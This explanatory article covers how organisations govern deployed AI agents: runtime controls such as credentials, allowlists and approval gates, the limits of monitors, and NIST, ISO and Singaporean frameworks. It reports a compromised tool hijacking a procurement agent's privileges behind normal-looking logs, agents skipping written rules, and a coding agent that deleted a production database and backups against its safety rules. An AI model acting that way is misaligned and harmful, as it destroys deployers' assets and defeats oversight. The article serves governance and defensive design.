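# Organisational governance of AI agents beyond runtime controls

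## AI agents, the organisations that deploy them, and runtime controls

Organisational governance of AI agents is the set of roles, decisions, procedures and norms by which an organisation directs the AI agents it deploys and answers for what they do. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, with limited human direction at each step. Companies use agents to resolve IT requests, write code, answer customers and prepare purchases. Runtime controls help keep agents within limits. They are technical mechanisms that allow, deny, delay, escalate, change or record an agent's actions while it is running. People have to do much of the rest, including deciding what the organisation will use an agent for, finding out what the law requires, and listening when someone outside the organisation objects to what the agent did.

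The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, reports no consensus on what "agent" means. It instead describes features that agents commonly share: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Software agents that follow fixed rules have long existed, but the current concern is with agents built on generative AI models, whose next step is harder to predict.

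### From an instruction to an effect

A chatbot that only answers produces text for a person to act on or ignore, whereas an agent can take the action itself. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), produced by six security agencies, makes the same distinction between generative AI and agents. Chatbots and agents both usually run on a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. An agent's developers have also connected the model to tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching a database, sending an email or making a payment.

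*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) describes a procurement agent that can search vendor catalogues, retrieve contract data, compare quotes and draft purchase orders. Suppose the company also lets it place small orders, and an office manager asks in one sentence for thirty desk lamps at a reasonable price. The model writes a request that names the catalogue tool and the search terms. A surrounding program, often called the orchestrator, runs the search and returns the results to the model. Three vendors sell suitable lamps. The model then requests the contract records, which show that one vendor has agreed to a discount, and compares the quotes. Its last request names the purchase-order tool and gives a vendor number, a quantity and a price. The purchasing system creates the order, the vendor ships the lamps, and the company owes the vendor payment.

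The agent has committed the organisation that deployed it to a purchase, whereas a chatbot given the same sentence could only have recommended a vendor. IMDA classes actions that trigger a contract or a sale as hard to reverse.

How much an agent can do depends on its action-space and its autonomy, which IMDA treats separately. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which its tools and permissions determine. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can choose how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. A deployer can restrict either one without changing the other. For example, an agent with permission to change any file in a system might still need a person's approval at every step, while an agent that plans its work freely might have read-only access.

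### Provider, deployer, user and affected person

The provider is the organisation that builds or supplies an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses an agent in its own work or services. In the lamp order, the provider is the software company that sold the procurement agent, and the deployer is the office manager's employer. The office manager is the user, the person who gives the agent its instructions or works with its output. An affected person is anyone affected by the agent's action, whether or not they use the agent. The two vendors who lost the order are affected persons, and they may not know that an agent compared their quotes.

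Real supply chains have more links. IMDA's diagram includes the developers of the underlying model, the companies that run agent platforms and the suppliers of individual tools. It ends with the end user and leaves out outsiders, such as a vendor whose quote was not chosen. Yet IMDA elsewhere lists biased vendor selection, grant payments and hiring decisions among the harms an agent can do, and all of these can affect outsiders.

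One company can hold several of these roles. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, builds an agent platform for business software called Hero, which makes it a provider. It has also replaced its own system for internal IT requests with an agent built on Hero, so it is a deployer too. Its employees are users when they file a ticket, and an employee whose access request the agent wrongly denies is also an affected person. When the provider and deployer are separate companies, the deployer may see little of how the agent works or what it does with data. IMDA holds that the deployer is still accountable and should ask the provider for disclosures and logs. If the deployer cannot get them, it should give the agent less to do.

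### What the controls do at the moment of action

Every tool call in the lamp order passed through the orchestrator. Koch notes that runtime checks usually attach there because software can still inspect an action before it has any effect outside the system.

The first control is limited credentials, which are keys or tokens that identify an agent to other systems and give it only the access its task requires. The purchasing system checks the procurement agent's token and lets it create an order, but the payroll system denies it access to its records. IMDA advises that such permissions should expire after a set time or at the end of a session, and should never exceed those of the person for whom the agent acts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners specifically warn that if a system checks permissions only when the agent starts up, an attacker who gains control later can exploit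 an old "allow" decision.

An allowlist is a list of permitted values, and the software rejects anything else. In Koch's case, the software looks up the vendor's number immediately before creating the order and doesn't create it if the number is missing from the list. The check is fast and exact, but it can't catch errors in the list. For example, a vendor that the company meant to drop last year will pass until somebody removes it.

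An approval gate holds an action for a person to review. In Koch's example, the threshold is 5,000 euros. The lamps are ordered without review, while an order for 9,000 euros waits until someone with authority approves it, and the gate records who approved it and when. A gate that checks each order separately would pass three orders of 3,000 euros each to the same vendor. Koch notes that an agent can look harmless at every step and still produce an unacceptable result over the whole sequence, so a good control has to take account of what the agent has already done. IMDA advises building the gate into the system itself, since an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its written instructions. It also warns that people who approve requests tend to trust a system that has been right before, which can lead them to approve requests without checking them.

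Logging records which tool an agent called, with what values and what result, so that somebody can later reconstruct the sequence, but it does not stop any action. Koch reserves the term "runtime guardrail" for mechanisms that intervene, which excludes logging, but logging is still a runtime control in the wider sense because it operates as the agent acts. Even a complete log can mislead. The security agencies describe a procurement agent that has excessive privileges and is connected to a minor tool that an attacker has compromised. The attacker uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. Because each log entry carries the identity of a trusted agent, the log looks normal and the attack is discovered late.

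Anomaly detection is meant for cases of this sort. It compares an action with the usual pattern and flags or holds whatever departs from it. IMDA's examples are an agent that opens a database outside its area of work and one that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. The agencies are cautious about how much it would help against a stolen identity. It would miss an impostor who behaves normally.

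Shutdown is the bluntest of the controls. Operators end the agent's process, withdraw its credentials or cut its network access to stop it from acting further. This does not undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email or making a payment. Agents act so quickly that, as IMDA warns, oversight may not catch an unauthorised action before it does harm.

Some runtime controls are more dependable than others. IMDA prefers fixed limits, such as a tool the agent cannot call, to controls with less certain outcomes. Checks that must judge whether an action is harmful are less dependable. Koch cites results for ToolSafe, a system that examines an agent's steps one by one, which cut harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average, leaving about a third in place.

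### Governance and its documents

The approval gate enforces the figure of 5,000 euros that somebody chose, but it cannot determine whether that figure is right or whether the company should let an agent buy things at all. Organisational governance covers both of those decisions.

Dayos's IT agent shows governance and runtime controls working together. Before the launch, the company scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of tickets, on its own. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and an engineer must sign off the repair. It does not touch the last 10%, which includes security changes. The permissions and approval steps that hold the agent to these tiers are runtime controls. The scoring was governance, and so was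 the decision to have a designated reviewer audit a sample of the automated tickets biweekly. The case is thin evidence because it reports an annual saving of $121,000 in licence fees but no error rate for the tickets that nobody reviews.

Several kinds of document shape decisions like these, and they differ in who writes them and what happens to an organisation that ignores them. A law, such as the European Union's AI Act, binds everyone it covers, and a regulator or court can penalise a breach. A technical standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, is a specification that a standards body publishes after its members agree on it. Following a standard is usually voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract requires it. A voluntary framework recommends a structure and practices, with no penalty for ignoring them. Examples are the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the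 US standards agency, and IMDA's framework in Singapore. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the country's digital ministry at the launch, describes IMDA's framework as guidance for organisations. An internal policy is a rule that an organisation makes for itself and can enforce on its own staff.

The purchase limit belongs to the last group. Koch states explicitly that neither ISO nor NIST implies such a figure, so a company that allows a 9,000-euro order has broken its own rule and possibly no other. Confusing documents with mechanisms can do more damage. Koch observes that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its deployed agent still lacks meaningful runtime controls.

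### Capability and adoption in late 2026

The security agencies advised organisations in May 2026 to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Agents can already attempt much more than that. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by their time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an agent is expected to complete at a given success rate. METR publishes horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%. In its original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

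METR's estimates of how fast agents' time horizons are growing are more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's method, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An agent also fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon, which few employers would accept from unsupervised work. Agents remain weaker on tasks whose success can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed for them by models to be useful. Many of the tasks that an organisation might give an agent, such as ranking suppliers or weighing a complaint, are more like this work than like writing code that can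 be checked with tests.

For now, mostly large organisations use AI agents at scale. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Official surveys give lower figures even for AI of any kind. The UK's Office for National Statistics reported that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) put the share of US firms at about 18% in April. These surveys count different things, and larger firms generally report more use.

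Some of those deployers have become more careful about removing the human check. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by the trade publication VentureBeat of organisations that use autonomous agents. In August 2026, a majority of respondents (56%) still let certain changes to live systems go ahead on automated test results alone, or were preparing to do so within a year, down from 75% in July. That is a large fall for one month, and differences between the two samples may account for part of it.

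A deployer still has responsibilities when every runtime control works as designed. Suppose the procurement agent holds the right credentials, picks a vendor from the allowlist, stays under the limit and leaves a complete log. Its comparison of quotes may still have put small suppliers at a disadvantage, which is hard to write as a rule for software to check. An employee may have noticed this and seen no point in raising it. The company may not have checked whether the law requires it to tell vendors that an agent compares their quotes. A vendor who thinks the outcome is wrong may find no one with the authority to change it.

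## Which governance duties a runtime control cannot carry out

A company that wants its procurement agent to treat suppliers fairly has to decide where to implement that requirement. It could change how the agent ranks quotes, check each order before it goes out, audit a batch of orders afterwards, or give the job to an employee. Koch proposes a method for making this choice one requirement at a time.

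### Koch's method

Koch separates four things that organisations tend to confuse. A governance objective is an aim, such as accountability or limited access. A technical control is a mechanism that puts part of that aim into practice. Runtime guardrails are the technical controls that intervene in an action. Assurance evidence is the record of which controls exist, whether they ran and what effect they had. For example, a company's objective might be to pay only suppliers it has vetted. The allowlist check is then a guardrail, and a signed trace of each check and order is evidence.

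Each proposed control then has to fit a tuple, an ordered list with a fixed number of entries:

$$\kappa = \langle a, x, r, \phi, \delta, \epsilon, o \rangle$$

Here $a$ is the person or agent that acts, $x$ is the kind of action, and $r$ is the resource or outside effect that the control protects. The condition $\phi$ must hold, and the decision $\delta$ is to allow, deny, escalate, rewrite or only log. The control must leave evidence $\epsilon$, and the owner $o$ answers for the control. In the vendor rule, the procurement agent ($a$) tries to create a purchase order ($x$) against a vendor record ($r$). The condition ($\phi$) is that the vendor is on the approved list, the decision ($\delta$) is allow or deny, the evidence ($\epsilon$) is a signed trace, and the owner ($o$) is the procurement department.

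The approval rule for purchases above 5,000 euros fits just as well, with the approval as its condition and the gate's record as its evidence. Koch's requirement that supplier ranking stay fair, explainable and contestable is harder to fit. The actor, the action and the owner are easy to name, but software cannot look up a condition such as "the ranking is fair".

Koch next scores each requirement on six criteria. He publishes only an overall rating: high for the vendor list and the spending limit, low for fair ranking. Taken one criterion at a time, the vendor rule and the ranking rule compare like this:

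| Criterion | What favours a runtime check | Approved vendors only | Fair, contestable ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | Only a check before the action can prevent the harm | The order commits the company at once | Unfairness often shows only across many orders |
| Observability before the action | Software can see the facts it needs | The vendor number and the list are both in the system | The supplier may hold facts that the system lacks |
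| Determinacy of the rule | The rule is crisp | A vendor is on the list or it isn't | "Fair" needs interpretation |
| Judgement required | Little social or ethical judgement | None at the moment of the check | Judgement is most of the task |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | The company may be unable to cancel a shipped order | The company can correct later rankings, though a lost contract may stay lost |
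| Clarity of evidence | A log shows what happened and who was responsible | One trace covers the whole decision | An audit may support more than one reading |

The spending limit scores much like the vendor rule, since the amount is in the request and the company has already picked the figure.

These criteria mix how badly the company needs to act before the harm occurs (timing and reversibility) with whether software can do so (observability, determinacy and judgement). A requirement can score high on need and low on feasibility. For example, a supplier that loses a two-year contract to an unfair ranking may never get it back, but a check on the order would not have detected the unfairness. Koch proposes sending ambiguous and high-impact decisions to a person by default. He assigns the ranking rule to the design of the ranking, a periodic audit and human review of exceptions.

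Koch warns that translating a broad requirement into a rule software can check may narrow it into a misleading heuristic. If a company replaced the ranking rule with a requirement that every shortlist include one small supplier, for example, the agent could comply and still put the small supplier last every time. Koch also calls his own criteria heuristic, and he has not tested the method on a working deployment, so a score is a structured opinion. Some of the criteria, though, have a firmer basis in computer science.

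### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Koch draws on a result from Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it if the next step would break a policy. Firewalls and operating system access checks work this way. Such a monitor has information only about the current run, not including what the program will do later, and it must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties.

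A safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens. Any violation shows at a definite point in the run, and nothing that comes later can repair it. In symbols, if a run $\sigma$ breaks the policy $P$, then

$$\exists i \; \forall \tau : \; \sigma_{\leq i}\,\tau \notin P$$

There is some step $i$ such that the first $i$ steps of the run, followed by any continuation $\tau$, break the policy.

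One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read yet" state and switches to another at the first read. After that, it terminates the program if the program tries to send. Both purchasing rules have this form. An order to an unlisted vendor breaks the vendor rule as soon as the system creates it, and later orders to approved vendors don't undo the violation. A monitor can also enforce a cap on a running total. As Ray (2026) explains in *What Can Be Enforced?*, it keeps a counter for each recipient and blocks any transfer that would push the day's total over the cap. A counter for each vendor would catch the three orders of 3,000 euros that pass a gate that checks each order separately.

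Other rules have no definite point of failure. Schneider imagines a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it can't guarantee delivery, because the seller may stop acting altogether. A monitor also can't enforce rules about information flow, because whether a secret influenced an output depends on what the output would have been had the secret been different, and a single run doesn't show that. Fair ranking seems to raise the same problem. Checking whether a supplier's size counted against it requires knowing how the agent would have ranked the same quote from a larger firm. Schneider's monitor has only the one ranking, but an auditor can make the comparison with test cases.

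Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) analyses a more powerful kind of monitor, the "edit automaton", which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. It can simulate a series of actions and carry them out only once the series turns out to be valid, much as a database holds a transaction until it is complete. It can therefore enforce the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit, by releasing no actions until the audit occurs. This rule is not a safety property, because a program that has not yet performed an audit could still do so later.

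A runtime monitor can pretend to carry out an action and decide later whether to allow it, but only if the action can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide not to send it. A monitor also cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it does not have.

AI agents are often used to send emails and move money. Ray proves that a gate that must decide before such an action takes effect cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the gate lets the payment through, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may have interrupted a run that would have obeyed the rule. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes the same limit in a gate that refuses incorrect bookings. Because the gate can block wrong actions but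 can't force the right ones, the failures that remain are omissions. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), rates runtime monitoring as the approach that best combines practicality with demonstrated safety gains, but notes that its guarantees cover only one step or a short series of steps.

Many organisational duties require people to do something, such as answer a complaint, and people usually breach these duties by failing to act.

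### A hearing for every rejected supplier

Suppose a company adopts the rule that every rejected supplier eventually gets a fair hearing. Its AI agent turns down a supplier's quote in March, and by June the supplier has not had a hearing. The company hasn't broken its rule, because the hearing could take place in July. The same will be true in any later month, so a monitor that can only watch and halt the agent never has a point at which to act.

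With a 30-day deadline, software can detect a violation, because on day 31 the rule has definitely been broken. The rule is now a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it, because stopping the program doesn't stop the deadline from passing. Schneider noticed this problem in rules that limit how long a user may wait for a resource.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) generalises this point by dividing actions into those that a monitor can control and those that it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a rule that bars logins for three units of time after a failure, because it controls the logins. It cannot enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three units of each request, because the event that completes the violation is a tick of the clock, which it can only observe. Likewise, software cannot ensure that a hearing happens on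 time. It can count the days, remind the reviewer on day 20 and alert a manager on day 31, but it cannot make either of them respond.

The company could turn the rule into a prohibition by blocking the agent from completing any purchase until the file holds a record of a hearing for each rejected supplier. A gate can enforce that wherever the purchase can wait, and staff who need the desk lamps will have a strong reason to hold the hearings. If they still don't, the purchase will stay blocked and no hearings will take place, but the software will have worked as designed, because a monitor can satisfy any such prohibition by blocking everything.

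Runtime controls cannot ensure that a reviewer treats a supplier fairly. Software can confirm that a meeting took place, that the reviewer was not the person who approved the purchase, and that the supplier received written reasons. But a reviewer could pass all three checks in a ten-minute call without considering anything the supplier said.

Perhaps a language model could read the transcript and judge whether a hearing was fair. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes using fixed rules for behaviour that a policy explicitly forbids, language models for ambiguous cases and people for escalations. Ray's analysis shows that, for a single decision on given information, a fallible judge has a minimum rate of false alarms for each rate of missed violations, and combining judges that use the same information cannot lower it.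 Better models with better information would improve this trade-off, but someone would still have to decide what a fair hearing is before anyone could count the judge's mistakes.

### Whether governance has to be executable

Some writers on agents hold that a rule which cannot intervene in an action has no real effect. Their best evidence is an accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a rental management platform. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that a coding agent deleted the company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours. The agent had safety rules and afterwards wrote that it had broken every one of them, according to Notebookcheck's *AI coding agent rips through startup's entire production database in 9 seconds*. The deletion took a single command, which needed no human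 confirmation. A risk committee could not have stopped it in those nine seconds, however often the committee met.

*Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) argues more generally that agents make thousands of decisions, each in milliseconds, in sequences that no committee can reconstruct, let alone review as they happen. Rules written two years earlier cannot anticipate these decisions, and an investigation that ends two years later cannot undo them. TechTarget's *Building governance for machine speed* concludes that periodic review of an agent is "essentially no review at all", because millions of decisions may precede a quarterly audit. IAPP's *Governing AI that actually listens* adds that inventories, risk registers and checklists reach the organisation but not the AI. Collard's *AI Agent Governance Part 2* (2026) reports the author Camille Stewart Gloster's view that governance exists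 only where it can shape and interrupt decisions as they happen.

The most careful version is that of Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*. They argue that governing a company's agents reduces to one object, a policy function that software evaluates before each action:

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

The inputs are the agent $A$, the steps it has taken so far $P_i$, its proposed action $s^*$, and a shared record $\Sigma$ of what the company's other agents have done. The output is the probability that the action would violate policy $j$. An engine combines the outputs for all policies and allows, steers or blocks the action. Its task is to get as much useful work as possible from the agents while keeping expected violations within a risk budget, $B$.

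The function takes the whole path as input, so it can catch a breach that no single step reveals, such as an external email sent after the agent has read confidential deal data. The engine can also require human approval as a step. Kaptein and colleagues doubt that approval can do much without the engine, since a reviewer given a lot of context and little time may approve actions without properly checking them. They do not count a check as governance if the agent can choose to skip it.

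The argument from speed is strong, but it applies only to enforcing a rule, which has to keep pace with the agent. Setting the rule, and revising it when it turns out badly, can take longer. If a committee takes six weeks to settle on a figure of 5,000 euros, the delay does no harm provided that the agent cannot make purchases in the meantime and that a gate applies the figure afterwards.

Kaptein and colleagues' scheme also needs that committee, because the organisation chooses the budget $B$ and the thresholds at which the engine steps in. They concede that, for many policies, what counts as a violation is as much a regulatory and organisational question as a technical one. This concession is significant because they are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing such an engine. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

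*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a working system with the same division. The software checks an agent's proposed actions against a company's rules and returns allow, review or deny. In 60,000 synthetic cases with predetermined answers, it allowed nothing that it should have stopped. This is good evidence about enforcement, but not about whether a company has chosen the right rules, and the developers do not claim that it is. They write that VeriWeave does not decide whether an organisation complies with the law, and they leave ownership of the norms with accountable people.

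A smaller test used 150 cases drawn from EU and Austrian regulation. Two people judged the cases independently and agreed on every one. The rule engines gave more cautious answers than the people did, and a language model's answers were closer to the people's. An engine can apply a rule correctly and still stop actions that informed people would permit. Detecting this requires comparing the engine's decisions with those people's judgments.

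VeriWeave's support for revision is similarly limited. It versions each set of rules, can replay an old request under the rules in force at the time, and can list which past decisions a new set would change. A member of staff has to read that list and decide whether the new set is right to deny actions that the old one allowed. Old rules may not anticipate new behaviour, which is a reason to repeat this review often and to have a default for actions that no rule covers. VeriWeave sends those actions to a person. This reintroduces the delay of human review, and if a company's agents do many unforeseen things, its reviewers will start rubber-stamping requests again.

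The executable view is right about a large class of rules. A ban on deleting a production database without confirmation scores high on Koch's criteria, because software can detect the command before it runs, the rule is precise and the damage may be permanent. A written instruction to the agent was a poor place for that ban. Moving such rules into software need not make an agent less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that fixed checks before an action raised both safety and task success on a benchmark, because they stopped errors from which the agent could not have recovered. The view is also right that a committee governs nothing if its decisions never change a permission, an approval queue or what an employee does. But changing what an employee does is as real an effect as the other two, and that effect depends on a person rather than on software.

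### Four duties under the same criteria

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations build a culture of taking risk seriously, understand their legal duties, engage with outsiders and provide a way to appeal. Koch does not score these duties, but his criteria apply to them.

Runtime controls can do little about risk culture, the shared habits that shape how people notice, discuss and act on risk. If an employee notices that an agent's rankings look skewed but says nothing, software has no action to intercept. A rule also cannot define how much people should doubt an agent's output. *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us*, a trade column in Enterprise AI World, suggests that without deliberate effort people start to treat that output as ground truth. Software can offer a confidential way to report concerns, and an approval log may show that a reviewer passes 200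 requests an hour. A manager still has to ask the reviewer why, and the reason may be a quota that the manager set.

Legal compliance divides more evenly between people and software. Working out whether a law covers the procurement agent, and what it requires, takes interpretation and often facts about the business that no log contains. Once a lawyer has an answer, software can enforce much of it. In examples that Kaptein and colleagues relate to the EU's AI Act, an engine can block an agent from starting if it lacks a documented purpose, risk classification and owner, or hold a high-risk agent's outside actions until a person approves them. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues record the date a legal source became available separately from the date it applies, so that the software does not treat a future duty as a present one.

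A runtime control cannot engage with people outside the organisation, mainly because it cannot observe some of the agent's effects on them. For example, a small supplier may have stopped bidding because the agent's quote form assumes that bidders have a warehouse, and the purchasing system has no record of bids that were never made. Software can send out a survey, sort the replies and track whether anyone has responded to them. But deciding whether to redesign the form, and how much extra to pay for lamps as a result, is a judgement about whose interests count.

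Appeals also need judgement, but software can do more of the work around them. A supplier appeals after the agent has acted and may bring facts the agent never had, which someone with authority has to weigh. The rest of the procedure consists largely of definite events, so software can notify the supplier of the decision, accept the appeal, keep the record together, hold the contract open where the purchase can wait, and cancel the order if the reviewer decides to.

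## The frameworks that describe organisational duties

A company that wants to give rejected suppliers a hearing can draw on NIST's framework, which has recommended a route for appeals since January 2023. A certifiable international standard followed that December. Between January and May 2026, a Singapore government agency, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and a group of six security agencies each issued guidance specific to AI agents. All five documents address who should be accountable. They differ most on whether people outside the organisation have any part in governing its agents.

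### How NIST built its framework

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers the policies, roles and culture that the other three depend on. Map establishes what a system is for, where it will operate and whom it may affect. Measure covers testing for the risks identified during mapping and tracking them over time. Manage covers deciding what to do about those risks and committing the resources.

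For the procurement agent, Govern would include naming the manager who is accountable for it. Under Map, the company would identify that the agent affects suppliers as well as staff. Under Measure, it might test whether small suppliers lose more often than their prices would account for, and under Manage it would correct the ranking or withdraw the agent.

Each function divides into categories, and each category into subcategories. Govern has 6 categories and 19 subcategories, Map has 5 and 18, Measure has 4 and 22, and Manage has 4 and 13, for a total of 19 categories and 72 subcategories. NIST warns that the subcategories are not a checklist. Organisations may adopt all of them or only some, in any order, though NIST expects most to set up Govern first and then start on Map. A companion Playbook, also voluntary, suggests ways to achieve each subcategory's outcome.

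Most subcategories describe an outcome without naming who should achieve it. Govern 1.6, for example, calls for "mechanisms" to inventory AI systems. A spreadsheet that one analyst updates once a year might count, and so might a live register that stops any unlisted agent from running. This loose wording helps the framework stay applicable as technology changes, but it also lets two companies claim the same outcome after doing very different amounts of work.

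### Law, leadership, culture, outsiders and appeals

Under Govern 1.1, an organisation should understand, manage and document the legal and regulatory requirements that involve AI. These are separate tasks. A lawyer may understand that a disclosure rule applies to the procurement agent while nobody changes the email that suppliers receive. Or someone may change the email without recording why, and a colleague may later change it back. Map 1.1 adds the laws specific to the setting where the system will run.

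Govern 2.3 is unusual because it names who must act. It makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. NIST also expects an organisation's governing authorities to determine its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it will accept in pursuit of its aims. Govern 1.3 ties the amount of risk management to that tolerance, and Measure 2.6 calls for evidence that the risk left in a system does not exceed it. If executives never set a tolerance, more junior staff have to guess one when they set a limit, such as 5,000 euros, on unreviewed orders.

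The Govern 4 category concerns culture. Its first subcategory calls for policies and practices that foster critical thinking and a "safety-first mindset". The other two call for teams to document the risks and possible impacts of their AI systems, tell others about the impacts, and have practices for testing, identifying incidents and sharing information. An auditor can ask to see the documents and incident reports, but a mindset leaves less evidence to check, and the framework doesn't provide a way to measure it.

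Govern 5 covers outside engagement. Under Govern 5.1, an organisation collects, considers, prioritises and integrates feedback about possible impacts on individuals and society from people "external to the team that developed or deployed the AI system". A procurement team that deploys a system could meet this wording by consulting the finance department, without speaking to any suppliers. Measure 1.3 names affected communities among those to consult when assessing a system, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the company decides how much it needs to hear from the people it affects. Govern 5.2 calls for a way to build "adjudicated feedback" into the system regularly, which means somebody has to rule on the comments before the engineers act on them.

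The framework addresses appeals in two places. Measure 3.3 calls for processes through which end users and impacted communities can report problems and appeal outcomes, and says the organisation should use the results when it evaluates the system. For example, if most suppliers who appeal are right, the company has learned something about its ranking as well as about those suppliers. Measure 3.3 is also the framework's clearest statement that people who never used a system may challenge it.

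Manage 4.1 includes "appeal and override" in the post-deployment monitoring plan, along with incident response, recovery, decommissioning and change management. An affected person starts an appeal, while the deployer's own staff carry out an override, so a company could easily have an override process without an appeal process. Neither subcategory sets a deadline, specifies who hears the appeal, or provides a remedy, so the deployer has to decide all three.

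### The revision of the NIST framework

NIST is replacing its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which now carries a notice that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment.

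"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term with which the US administration is trying to replace "artificial intelligence" (gHale, 2026, *AI Risk Management Framework Updated*). The new name therefore does not limit the framework to machines cleverer than people. NIST (2026) used the term a month earlier in a bulletin about attacks on "Agentic SI Systems".

The draft keeps the core recommendations and should be easier to use than the 2023 version, according to gHale. The emblem on NIST's announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The 2025 instruction is most relevant to Govern 3, which gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and to Map 1.2, which asks for demographic diversity among those who define a system's context. The outcomes on law, executive responsibility, culture, outside engagement and appeals mention none of the three subjects,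 so the instruction gives NIST no reason to drop them. Their numbers could still change if NIST removes or merges a category, so a company whose policy refers to "Govern 5" would do well to state what that category covers.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42005

A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself, not for how well any one product performs. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first such standard for AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), a conceptual comparison of the standard with the NIST framework and the EU's AI Act, explains that ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO's established standards on quality and information security. All of them follow a cycle called Plan-Do-Check-Act.

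For the procurement agent, a company would plan by writing an AI policy, assigning responsibilities and assessing the risks. It would then run the agent under the chosen controls, check whether they worked, correct the controls or the policy as needed, and repeat the cycle. An auditor would look for evidence that the company follows this cycle, such as a procedure changed in April after a March review found a fault.

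The main clauses, numbered 4 to 10, set the requirements for the management system. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives, and other annexes explain how to apply the controls and describe sources of risk specific to AI, such as a model whose accuracy drifts over time. An organisation can ask an accredited body to certify its management system. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. It covers the organisation's processes and may or may not be evidence about a particular agent.

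ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an impact assessment where a system could greatly affect individuals, groups or society. The assessment documents whom the system may affect and how, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on when to carry it out and how to record it. For the procurement agent, an ordinary risk assessment might concentrate on overpayment, fraud and late deliveries. An impact assessment would start with the effects on suppliers, such as a small firm losing its largest customer because the agent misread its quote. The company using the agent may lose nothing in that case, so a study of its own risks could miss the harm.

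Companies often use crosswalks, tables that match the clauses of one framework to those of another, to avoid doing the same work twice. Dhiman warns that crosswalks can make frameworks look interchangeable when they govern different things. NIST's framework covers managing risk over a system's life, while ISO's covers the organisation's management system. A company could therefore match its ISO policy on AI to NIST's Govern 1 without having mapped or measured the risks of any particular agent.

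### Guidance written for agents in 2026

IMDA launched Singapore's framework in January and published version 1.5 in May, after more than 60 companies commented on the first version. The framework has four parts: limiting risks before deployment, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions whether or not they follow the framework.

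IMDA suggests how a deployer might divide the work. Leaders decide what agents may be used for and how staff should escalate problems. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents and teach people to use them. Security teams set the baseline protections and attack the system to find weaknesses. Users attend training, follow the usage policy and report faults promptly. If a supplier provides the agent, the deployer should settle security, performance and data protection in the contract, and reconsider the deployment if the contract leaves gaps.

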